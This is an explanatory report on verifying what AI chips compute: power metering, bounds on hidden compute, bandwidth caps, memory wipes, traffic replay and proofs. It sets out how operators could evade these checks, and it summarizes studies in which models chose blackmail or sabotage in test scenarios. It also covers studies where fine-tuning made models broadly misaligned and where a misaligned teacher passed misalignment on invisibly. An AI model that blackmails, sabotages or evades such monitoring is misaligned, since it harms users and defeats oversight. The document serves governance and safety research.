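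Bulk inference jobs and servers that only read prompts can have a training-like rhythm, so an alarm would indicate a regular schedule but not necessarily training. Ko and Zhu used only synthetic readings and could not check their model against the private measurements of real facilities. Training may be easier to detect than their results suggest, since the model assumes that power falls by about 30% between phases, much less than the drops *EasyRider* describes.

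Measures that protect the grid from power swings may erase the training signal. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that evened out a very large cluster's power use, after which the pulses from training disappeared from the readings. Batteries between the chips and the grid could have a similar effect. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter on the chips' side of the battery or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Moving the meter would help less against smoothing software, which acts on the chips' own power draw.

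When one training job spans several campuses, their power use follows the same timing, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). Readings from the electricity grid could therefore link sites whose individual shares of the run looked modest. The method is of little use against small runs. In simulations, detection held when the hidden run used as little as a fifth of the load, the smallest share tested. The 200 chip-hour fine-tune, spread over 200 chips for an hour, would use about 0.2% of a 100,000-chip cluster.

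### How much work could a power reading miss?

An inspector who recognizes training still doesn't know how much of it took place, and most proposed limits are set in FLOP. A data center may have permission to fine-tune small models, so finding some training there would not prove a violation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, set aside the type of work and calculated how many operations could be hidden from a perfect power meter.

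Every operation uses energy, so total energy limits total work. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the numbers themselves, where the chip stores them and the chip's voltage. Measurements on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Two programs can therefore draw the same power while one does many times as much arithmetic as the other.

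The inspector starts from the declared work and calculates the most energy it could honestly have used, taking the highest plausible cost per operation and the highest plausible overhead, which is the power a chip draws whatever it is doing. Only a reading above that total is suspicious. But the declared work may really have cost the lowest plausible amount, and the difference between the two totals is energy that the meter cannot assign to anything. Dividing it by the least energy that a hidden operation could use gives the most hidden work that the energy could pay for:

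hidden operations ≤ (spread in cost per declared operation × declared operations + spread in overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. As declared work increases, the inspector is uncertain about more of the energy used, but less time remains for hidden work. The bound on hidden work is the smaller of the energy and time limits, calculated at the amount of declared work that makes this smaller limit largest.

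Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspector has confirmed the number format of the declared work, which narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden operations could use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, and overhead could vary by 41 watts. In the worst case, declared work fills 42% of the chip's time, and the energy that the inspector can't account for could power hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could do in the declared format, running nonstop. The chip could fit this work into the other 58% of the time because it runs twice as fast in a simpler number format. A ratio above 1 means that the power reading rules out almost no hidden work.

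That figure uses the most unfavorable assumption at every step, and there may be no real schedule that meets them all at once. To test what was achievable, the researchers ran pairs of programs that used the same total energy, one with only declared work and one with undeclared work. The undeclared work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for an A100 lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

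The bound falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Total power and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on similar chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much energy per operation as real language-model computation | 0.071 |
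| The chip stayed active throughout, which narrows its possible overhead | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work would give the largest reduction, but inspectors cannot yet achieve it in practice. The same work uses a different amount of energy at a different clock speed and voltage, so the inspector must know how fast the operator's chip ran. No method for checking this is ready to use, and without one the bound stays near 1. The value of 0.34 also assumes that the inspector's chips closely match the operator's. With chips from another manufacturer, it might be 0.54.

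The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator is hiding. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used by real language-model computation in only two configurations, and it was about five times that of the lowest-energy operation the chip could perform. An operator doing some other useful calculation might use less energy. They made all their measurements on A100s, using the chip's own energy counter in place of an external meter, and have not worked out a bound for many chips that share a power supply.

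As an illustration, 0.41 of a month's capacity on the cluster of 100,000 H100s is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to cross California's threshold. Even 0.059 of that capacity is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the unaccounted compute in the example ledger. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm this, so an inspector would have to establish it by replay.

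## Can an inspector confirm that chips run only declared models?

Under inference-only verification, the operator registers the models that a group of chips will serve by depositing a hash of each model's weights, and agrees to run nothing else on those chips. The inspector treats any other workload as a violation, whether it is a training run, a weather simulation or an unregistered chatbot. The inspector therefore doesn't have to recognize training, which an operator could disguise in new ways.

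The rule suits chips that serve customers. An operator would have to do its permitted training elsewhere, under other checks, and register every model it serves, including versions fine-tuned for individual customers.

Checking that chips run only declared models could also expose a company that secretly slants its chatbot before an election. Wherever the company trained the altered weights, it has to run them on the chips that answer the public, and some of the answers will differ from what the registered weights would have produced. Replay, attestation and cryptographic proofs could reveal this because they test which weights produced an answer. Memory wipes and limits on data flow cannot, because they only make large-scale training difficult.

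### Limits on data flow

Limiting the connections between groups of chips would simplify compute accounting and also help an inspector confirm that the chips run only declared models. Racks that train a large model together have to combine their proposed changes to the weights after every step, but racks that answer customers don't have to exchange this data.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much network traffic differs between training and answering questions for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. One set of changes to those weights takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so if a training step lasts ten seconds, each group of chips has to send and receive more than 100 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering questions at top speed produces at most about 720,000 tokens, or 1.4 megabytes, a second.

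An inspector could therefore disconnect the fast network between racks and cap the traffic on the ordinary one. A full update of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, is a trillion bytes. At 10 megabytes per second, sending it takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds ≈ 28 hours

The right bandwidth cap depends on the kinds of inference it has to allow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay, suggests 100 kilobytes per second for a rack that handles only text. It estimates that Google's traffic in late 2025 was about 20 kilobytes per second per hundred H100-equivalents. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose 1 megabyte per second after testing text, images and short videos. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification tools, allows 125 megabytes per second so that racks can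 also process many images.

| Limit | Inference it is meant to allow | Time to send one update of a trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB per second | Text | 116 days |
| 1 MB per second | Text, images and short videos at low volume | 12 days |
| 10 MB per second | Text at high volume | 28 hours |
| 125 MB per second | Large numbers of images | 2.2 hours |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their tests on two machines with two A100 chips each. Fine-tuning two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Among the generation tasks, images produced the most traffic, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had worried that large video files would exceed the traffic limit, but generating video takes so much computing that the files left the chips slowly.

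Images and video that a model receives are a bigger problem, because a chip can read them much faster than it can generate them. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack reading mostly images could need 30 to 60 megabytes a second. A cap of 10 megabytes a second would slow down such a service, as well as AI agents that work by looking at a computer screen. But a higher cap would also help anyone who is secretly training, in direct proportion.

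Lucid Computing estimates that, even with its high cap, training a model of 60 trillion weights, about ten times the size it assumes for today's largest, would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as usual. Part of the slowdown comes from a router that sends each request to a random rack, which makes it hard for racks to pass partial results to one another. The estimate comes from an AI research tool's analysis, and nobody has tested it. The company concedes that its guarantee is weaker for models smaller than today's largest and for entirely new training methods.

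Some existing training methods need much less communication because each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps between merges. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, one such method, DiLoCo, cut the traffic for a model with 8 billion weights from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run because each merge produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

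A bandwidth cap alone would have been less effective, because at 1 megabyte per second the ordinary run would need about 116 days to send its data, but the DiLoCo run would need only 28 hours. The delay grows with model size, and nobody has shown that methods like DiLoCo work at the largest scale. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized training run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

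Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor was also software running on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". A dependable limit would need a separate device, or slower cables that inspectors could examine.

Data-flow limits would not stop the company that slants its chatbot. Its fine-tune of 200 chip-hours would take about three hours on a single rack of 72 chips, with no traffic between racks. If the company trained the model elsewhere, it would only have to bring in the result. A LoRA adapter with 200 million weights, a plausible size for Llama 3.1 405B, takes up about 400 megabytes and could be transferred in 40 seconds under a limit of 10 megabytes per second.

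### Wiping the memory

A capped rack could still accumulate data over days or weeks, such as a partly trained model. Inspectors could prevent this by having the operator periodically erase everything and reload only registered weights. But the operator owns the machines, so inspectors need proof of each erasure.

*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a way to check that a machine has overwritten its memory. The inspector sends a short random seed, and the machine has to fill its memory with numbers calculated from that seed. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each reply. A machine that had kept something else in memory would have to recalculate the missing numbers and would reply too late. Amodo Design assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which the server's main processor could do about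 40,900 of the necessary operations. Rebuilding a missing number would take at least 65,536.

The machine has to hold all the numbers at once. Otherwise, an operator could wipe one device at a time, moving the hidden data to another device and back.

Amodo Design timed the calculation on a server with H200 chips and scaled the result up to NVIDIA's newer GB200 system. It estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray (one shelf of a rack) would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours with the disks included. The 24-hour figure is extrapolated from one drive, which was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 when the firm filled it. Filling its one terabyte took an hour and 35 minutes, and a GB200 system has about 15 terabytes of disk space. Amodo Design plans to test writing to several drives in parallel, and is considering data centers that keep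 the drives apart from the trays.

The data-flow limit determines how often the operator has to wipe. If a full update takes 28 hours to arrive, a 43-minute wipe every day would interrupt it and use about 3% of the chips' time, plus the time needed to reload the registered weights.

A wipe cannot clear all of the memory, because the wiping program and the drivers it needs occupy some of it. Amodo Design expects to reduce this remainder to less than a gigabyte, but says this needs more work. That space would be too small for a trillion-weight model but could still hold a 400-megabyte adapter.

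### Recording the traffic and replaying a sample

The inspector has to examine an answer to find out whether it came from the registered weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device on every link between a data center and the outside world. The device hashes every request and answer that passes through it. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the originals.

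Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator loads the matching requests and answers into a trusted cluster, where software compares them with the hashes and runs the registered model on the same requests. Any recorded answer that the model would not have given needs an explanation.

The chance of detection is calculated the same way as for replaying random segments of a training run. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. The number of checks needed does not depend on total traffic, so a service that handles billions of requests needs no more than a small one.

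The design does not require both sides to trust the same processor. A passive splitter in the optical cable copies the light that carries the hashes, which lets the operator confirm that the inspector receives nothing else. Details of network messages, such as their exact timing and arbitrary identification numbers, could also carry hidden information, so the gateway evens out the timing and replaces the numbers with random ones that the operator and inspector generate together.

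The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data center unnoticed, but it does not prevent the work itself. It is effective only if inspectors can be sure that no other connection exists. The operator also has to store the answers it sends. Chat services often send each token in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, so a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would have to store about 200 terabytes for each day. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

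Taps on the fast links between chips inside the data center would show more. But Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved engineering questions, including whether the split light would be strong enough without amplification.

### Matching answers to registered weights

A replay rarely reproduces an answer exactly, even when the operator is honest. A chatbot usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the operator has to record the random seed for the replay to make the same draws. Rounding also causes differences, as it does in training. The way a chip groups customers' requests can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the rounding and therefore the probabilities.

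These small changes matter only when a draw falls almost exactly on the boundary between two candidate tokens. But once one token differs, the rest of a newly generated answer may differ too. The checker can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer through the registered model and working out which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the recorded text before it. It then counts the positions where that choice differs from the recorded token. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes treat a mismatch of about 1% as unsuspicious.

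Suppose that honest answers differ from the replay at 1% of positions, and that the differences are independent. A 500-token answer then has five mismatches on average. If the inspector flags answers with 20 or more mismatches, only about one honest answer in three million will be flagged by chance. An answer from altered weights will usually be flagged if it differs from the replay at noticeably more than 4% of positions.

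The slanted chatbot would probably do so only in the conversations its training was meant to influence. If those make up one conversation in 1,000, checking 3,200 answers gives a 96% chance of including at least one. If they make up one in 100,000, the chance falls to 3%, and the inspector would need to check about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance.

The replay takes little compute because it only has to read text that already exists. If each question and answer together contain 1,000 tokens, reading 300,000 such pairs with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The secret fine-tune would take the same amount, or about 200 chip-hours. An inspector could run the replay every week on a small trusted cluster, as long as the operator allowed its model and its customers' conversations onto the cluster.

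An inspector who has the exact weights and the seed can apply a much stricter test than the one in *API-TAIL*, which has to work from text answers without the seed.

More detailed records would make the test stricter. Fine-tuning slightly changes a model's probabilities even when its chosen words stay the same, and Chauvin and colleagues used this to detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning in small models. If the operator recorded some of the model's internal values as well as its answers, almost any answer from the altered weights might reveal the change. Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE to record such values during both fine-tuning and inference.

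Amodo Design is building a pilot on a rack of H200 chips that combines network taps with DiFR, a method for matching outputs despite numerical differences. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a testbed at Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

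A chip could also use a secure enclave to sign an attestation of the software and weights it has loaded. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, rates this as feasible in the near term. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service, and that Google and Amazon do not offer it in the products through which customers use hosted models. If a regulator required it within two or three years, the survey expects that companies could comply by adapting existing equipment.

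A signed statement about a machine does not necessarily identify the model behind a particular answer, because one machine may hold several. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) aims to assure a customer or auditor that the provider used the requested model and not a smaller one. Signed statements and the paper's method both depend on secure hardware, while replay depends on the security of the recorded traffic and the trusted cluster.

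### Checking without seeing the model

Replay on a trusted cluster requires the operator to bring its most valuable secrets into that cluster. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a way for an inspector to rule out large training runs without learning what the chips compute.

If a data center only serves a fixed model, anyone with a frozen copy of the model and its software can reproduce any single answer from a small input with little computing. Even the largest ordinary request, about a million tokens, takes up only about 2 megabytes. A large training run cannot be divided into small, independent pieces, because every step depends on all the steps before it. Reproducing the final weights of a model trained on a trillion tokens would take about 2 terabytes of text, a million times as much as the largest ordinary request,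 and vastly more computing.

An operator might try to present each training step as a separate small job. But each step starts from the current weights and the running averages that training programs keep for them. For a trillion-weight model, these total roughly 10 terabytes, about five million times the size of a million-token request.

Reuter and colleagues call work "compartmentalized" if it divides into small independent pieces. In their protocols, the inspector limits the input, output and computing that each piece may use, and the operator shows that its recorded traffic stays within those limits. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass the protocols while carrying out a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to get around them.

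The limits could also constrain a secret fine-tune if the frozen copy's hash matches that of the weights the regulator approved. An altered model's answers would then depend on data outside the frozen copy, and a 400-megabyte adapter would not fit into a 2-megabyte input. Without the hash check, the operator could freeze the altered model and pass the inspection.

Zero-knowledge proofs could connect an answer directly to registered weights while keeping the weights private. Their cost is the main obstacle. Small informal tests have found that proving one generated token takes more than a million times as much computing as generating it. Random sampling makes this less prohibitive than it appears. If an operator set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it could prove

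0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = one token in a billion

The operator would not know in advance which tokens the inspector would choose. But the inspector would have a 90% chance of catching a cheat only if there were about 2.3 billion false tokens, or 4.6 million answers of 500 tokens each. Sampling at this rate could constrain a covert project that moved large amounts of data, but would almost certainly miss a few thousand slanted conversations.

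The proofs could also take much more computation, because a model calculates each new token from the whole conversation before it. A proof that covered 10,000 earlier tokens might take up to 10,000 times as much work as one that covered only the newest token. The operator might avoid this by publishing hashes of the intermediate results it had already stored for the earlier tokens, so that each proof covered only the newest token. The inspector would then have to check those results separately.

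Other researchers reduce the computation needed for verification by changing the model. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a customer confirm that an answer came from registered weights without storing the weights or repeating the main calculation. It works only on models whose main calculations consist of additions and multiplications, which are easier to prove than the operations in ordinary language models. It does not keep the model or the input confidential. In the experiments, the checker also accepted some correction values without verifying them, so the researchers do not claim complete verification of a language model's output.

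### Plan A and reinforcement learning

Inference-only verification is central to Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the two governments delay the development of AI far beyond human ability from 2030 to 2040. Chips would remain available to serve customers in the meantime, so the governments need a way to confirm that nobody is using them for forbidden training.

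The plan combines several of the methods above. Operators remove the fast network between racks, limit the remaining traffic and periodically wipe the memory. Network taps record what goes in and out, and inspectors replay a sample using only approved models and inference software. An operator would need to defeat all of these methods together, so no single one has to be perfect.

How much the scheme must slow training on monitored chips depends on what share of chips inspectors never find. If 1.5% of the world's chips are hidden, they can do about 1/67 of the total work. Slowing training on the monitored chips by much more than a factor of 67 then brings little further benefit, because a cheat would do better to use the hidden ones. Lucid Computing's estimated slowdown by a factor of 350 would be enough in that case. If only 0.1% were hidden, inspectors would have reason to aim for a factor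 of 1,000.

Reinforcement learning is the most serious difficulty for the plan because much of it is inference, in which the model writes the answers it will train on. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a developer could do 95% of the computing on declared inference chips and the other 5% on hidden ones. Limits on data flow would barely slow this down, since the answers are text, which takes little bandwidth to send.

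Strict replay would catch it, because the model writing the answers changes during training and so does not match the registered weights. But a replay that tolerates 1% of mismatches leaves room for a small share of unregistered output, and according to the essay a small share could be enough, since reinforcement learning needs only the most useful answers. The essay therefore proposes three thresholds, any one of which it expects would make such training impractical with today's methods:

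- Inspectors account for more than 95% of the computing or memory on the inference chips.
- Operators wipe the memory every few minutes.
- Replay leaves less than 0.01% of the output unexplained.

Wiping every few minutes is impossible if a wipe takes 43 minutes. The replay threshold is a hundred times stricter than the tolerance of current prototypes. Lucid Computing says developers might have to redesign their models and software to remove sources of random variation before replay could work reliably. Accounting for 95% of the computing is similar to the compute accounting that inspectors would already need, and has the same uncertainty about how efficiently the chips could have done the declared work. The 95% figure also assumes that hidden chips make up about 5% of the total. If inspectors found nearly all the hidden chips, unverified work on the declared chips would matter more, and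 the 95% threshold would have to rise.

When the essay first appeared, nobody had demonstrated a system that met any of these thresholds, and its author thought it was unclear whether governments could introduce one quickly. The author later became more optimistic and expected prototypes of stricter replay and memory accounting within months. The essay estimates that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked around any of these measures, if they could do so at all. This estimate does not cover a situation in which AI systems are rapidly developing new methods.

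Supporters of the plan want engineers to begin now. Rodriguez and Cox report from an interview about the plan that supporters hope the work will include "inference-only retrofit kits" for existing data centers. Cankaya also recommends starting with an inference-only demonstration, so that companies and governments can judge the approach before anyone tries to verify training.

The distinction between inference and training may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that models can do more when they reason for longer before answering, without any change to their weights. A perfect inference-only check would confirm that the registered model was running, but a developer could still make that model more capable by giving it more computing time for each question.

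## Which training runs could go unnoticed?

The smallest runs are the easiest to miss. Take a fine-tune of 10²¹ FLOP, about four times as large as the one in the opening example. An H100 at full speed can do 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so the job needs

10²¹ FLOP ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip-day) ≈ 11.6 chip-days

Twelve H100s could finish the fine-tune in a day. An operator with 100,000 H100s has three million chip-days in a 30-day month, so the fine-tune would use about 1/259,000 of the month's compute, far too little to notice in a ledger.

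Chip records are little better at exposing the job. At an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the firmware would take about 1.16 snapshots during the job, and the chance that it takes none is e^(−1.16), or 31%. In Shavit's example, 62 inspections a month give a 90% chance of catching a 3,819-chip run. The same inspections would have about a 0.07% chance of catching this job. Under his formula, the operator's chips would need about 628,000 inspections a month, more than six per chip. Even reading every chip would expose the job only 69% of the time, because the other 31% of the time no chip would have a record of it.

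An inspector could reach that 69% chance without visiting every chip if the chips sent each hash to a server that the inspector trusts, as one version of Shavit's design allows. The operator would then have to explain about 300,000 hashes a month. Taking snapshots twice as often would raise the chance to 90% but also double the time that training jobs lose to pauses.

Many fine-tunes are smaller still. One pass over three million tokens with a model of a trillion weights takes

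6 × 10¹² weights × 3 × 10⁶ tokens = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or five chip-hours at full speed. A rack of 72 chips could do it in about four minutes, or about 12 at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. The table compares runs of several sizes on the 100,000-chip cluster, all at full speed:

| Run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Share of a month's capacity | Chance that any chip records it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
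| 3 million tokens, trillion-weight model | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 | 1 in 14 million | 2% |
| 41 million tokens, trillion-weight model | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 68 | 1 in 1 million | 25% |
| Fine-tune of 10²¹ FLOP | 10²¹ | 278 | 1 in 259,000 | 69% |
| Shavit's example | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.75 million | 1 in 26 | Nearly 100% |

Sensors on individual chips can recognize training within seconds, but an alarm from one rack would be lost among thousands of false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues' test for a whole building gathers evidence for up to a day, and a short job would be long over by then.

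### How much a small fine-tune can change

Fine-tuning on three million tokens can be enough to change a model's behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe tests that put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. It behaved badly in 22% of them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on three million tokens of conversations in which it advised users on ethical dilemmas the users faced, and the rate fell to about 1%. Training on situations that resembled the test took about 85 million tokens to get the same improvement. The smaller dataset also did better on a broader audit of the model's behavior.

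In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents and then on sets of 1,250 to 80,000 examples. At every set size, the model behaved better than one trained on the examples alone. Both experiments were meant to improve the model, but a company training a model away from its published principles might need no more compute.

Fine-tuning can also change much more than its designers intend. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the dataset contained about three million tokens.

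Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, with 6,000 examples in each. Every set of bad advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while good advice in the same fields did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues, who found that models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. In some of Turner's experiments, the only change to the model was a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix.

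Later experiments found the same effect in other models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,100 examples per dataset, and each run took only 20 to 75 minutes on one chip. The fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model gave misaligned answers 83% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original. Part of that increase is the trained behavior itself, because the test questions covered the same topics and tasks as the training sets. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 35% across several models and subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the rate in a 70-billion-weight Llama model from zero to 40.7%.

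The exact percentages are less reliable than the effect itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies use a small set of questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and that the results depend on the AI judge and its cut-off scores. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned. The researchers ran their own benchmark, which has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, on eight open models and 13 training datasets. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, which supports the view that the bad answers cause it. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways.

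Surface features of the training data also affect emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter model and seemed to cure it with only 40 good examples, but the rapid cure largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training prompts, but not their content, weakened the effect by 52.5% on average.

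Accidental changes are therefore hard to predict, but a company that wants to slant its chatbot can choose the data, test the result and try again. Thirty attempts at 15 chip-hours each would use 450 chip-hours, or one part in 160,000 of the month's capacity. So a broken promise about a model's principles may involve the kind of training that is hardest to find.

### The altered model in service

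The training may last minutes, but the altered weights stay in memory for as long as the company serves them, so chip records are much more likely to catch the weights than the training. In the example ledger, inference uses the equivalent of 45,000 chips for the whole month, and about 95% of those chips would take at least one snapshot. If they all served the altered model, five inspections of randomly chosen chips would have a 94% chance of finding a snapshot of it. If the company used it only in the week before the election, nine inspections would have a 90% chance. Reloading the approved weights before a visit would not hide the altered model, because the earlier hashes would still be on the chip.

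An inspector is less likely to find the altered model if only some customers get it. With 1,000 chips serving it for a month, 62 inspections would have a 45% chance of finding it, and the inspector would need about 240 for a 90% chance. The firmware must also record any adapter along with the main weights, or the inspector would have to rely on replaying answers.

### Chips outside the count

Training could go unnoticed on old chips without recording firmware, exempt chips and unregistered chips, because a ledger does not include their hours and an inspector cannot sample their records. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would record all the traffic of a known data center, but their work does not cover undeclared chips.

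An exemption too small for a large training run can be more than enough for a small one. The 313 H100s that could not reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a year could complete the 10²¹ FLOP fine-tune in 53 minutes. Shavit adds that developers can often train small models on a few consumer graphics cards, which his scheme deliberately does not monitor.

Fine-tuning a model requires a copy of its weights, so controlling the weights may be easier than controlling the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely. Baker and colleagues mention encrypting the weights so that only chips with the right security features can read them. Copying a 405-billion-weight model out of a data center would take about 22 hours over a link capped at 10 megabytes per second, and a gateway would record the transfer. But the company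 that trained the model may have made copies before monitoring began, so the protection would have to start during the original training. The checks on registered chips apply again if the company brings the altered model back to serve the public, but not if it keeps the model for private use elsewhere.

A large run could also be split among many small sites. Compute accounting would detect this if the inspector added up the hours across every registered site, and so would a random sample of all the operator's chips. Unregistered sites are harder to find, but they are expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B within the constraints of a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues would cost about $441 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost several billion dollars.

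Spending like that leaves traces in purchases of hardware, buildings and labor. The paper compares the problem to money laundering, where banks and regulators look for customers who break large transactions into amounts below the reporting threshold. It also argues that chip tracking and whistleblowers would help, and that finding and inspecting one site could expose the others. It concedes that no single tool would defeat a determined government, so it relies on combining them. Fine-tuning a model on one rack takes too little money and too few staff to be likely to leave such evidence.

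### Other goals inside an authorized run

An operator can also hide forbidden training inside a permitted run. The chip-hours would match the declaration, the power readings would look like training, and the snapshots would come from a declared run, so only the transcript could reveal the forbidden training.

An operator could leave some of the training data out of the transcript. If the omission were three million tokens, about one part in five million of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, an inspector who replayed a few random segments would almost certainly miss it. Wang and colleagues advise developers to give priority to checking data near the end of training. Because the last stages of a run are usually short, an inspector could improve the odds of detection by replaying them in full and only sampling the rest.

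Even if the transcript includes the data, somebody still has to recognize what the data are for. Jin and colleagues test whether the records of a fine-tune are faithful and whether the company did the calculations honestly, but a run with a forbidden purpose could pass both tests. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the model's behavior didn't visibly change until bad health advice made up 25% of the data, or insecure code 75%. Someone reading the data would probably notice either share. A company with a narrower aim might need a smaller share, which would be harder to spot.

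Reading the training data may not reveal misalignment when one model helps to train another, which is a common way to develop AI. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned "teacher" guide a "student" that started from the same original model. In one experiment, the training text consisted of correct answers to math problems, and the student's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to about 22%. With general questions and answers, the rate reached about 72%, even after a filter had removed the harmful ones. The misalignment came from the teacher's guidance and was not visible in the text. An inspector should therefore ask for the hash and training transcript of every model that wrote or scored any of the training data.

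Tests of the finished model would provide separate evidence. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, that increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one they compared. It increased even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, before ordinary tests detected any change. They caution that they already knew which misbehavior to look for and that it was easy to provoke. Nobody has shown that the same approach would detect a chatbot's hidden preference for one candidate.

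### Reinforcement learning fed by permitted inference

An operator could use its permitted inference chips to generate the answers for reinforcement learning and unregistered chips only to update the weights. At the 95-to-5 split estimated earlier, 1,000 unregistered chips running for a month could support a run of about 14 million chip-hours, nearly half the size of Meta's.

The inspector's records would list the generation of training text as inference, which is accurate but incomplete, and power readings would be consistent with that label. Snapshots and strict replay could both reveal changing weights, but neither would detect a run that trained only on answers from the registered model.

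A database of jobs like the one Dean and Larsen propose may offer better clues. If a company account had collected millions of answers for no evident purpose, the inspector would have a reason to interview the account's owner. This evidence is weaker for small runs. The experiments on o3-mini needed only a score for each answer, not bad examples. A few thousand answers would not stand out in the traffic of a popular chatbot.

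### Changes that need no training

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also edit them directly, which takes so little computing that neither a ledger nor a power meter would register it. The edit still changes the weights, so snapshots, hashes and replay would be as likely to catch it as to catch a fine-tuned model in service.

The software that runs a model can also change its behavior without changing the weights. Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers by adding a fixed pattern to its internal signals as it ran. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that similar adjustments reduced the 70-billion-weight Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%. A hash of the weights would not detect such adjustments, so an inspector would also need to check the serving software or replay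 answers using an approved copy of that software.

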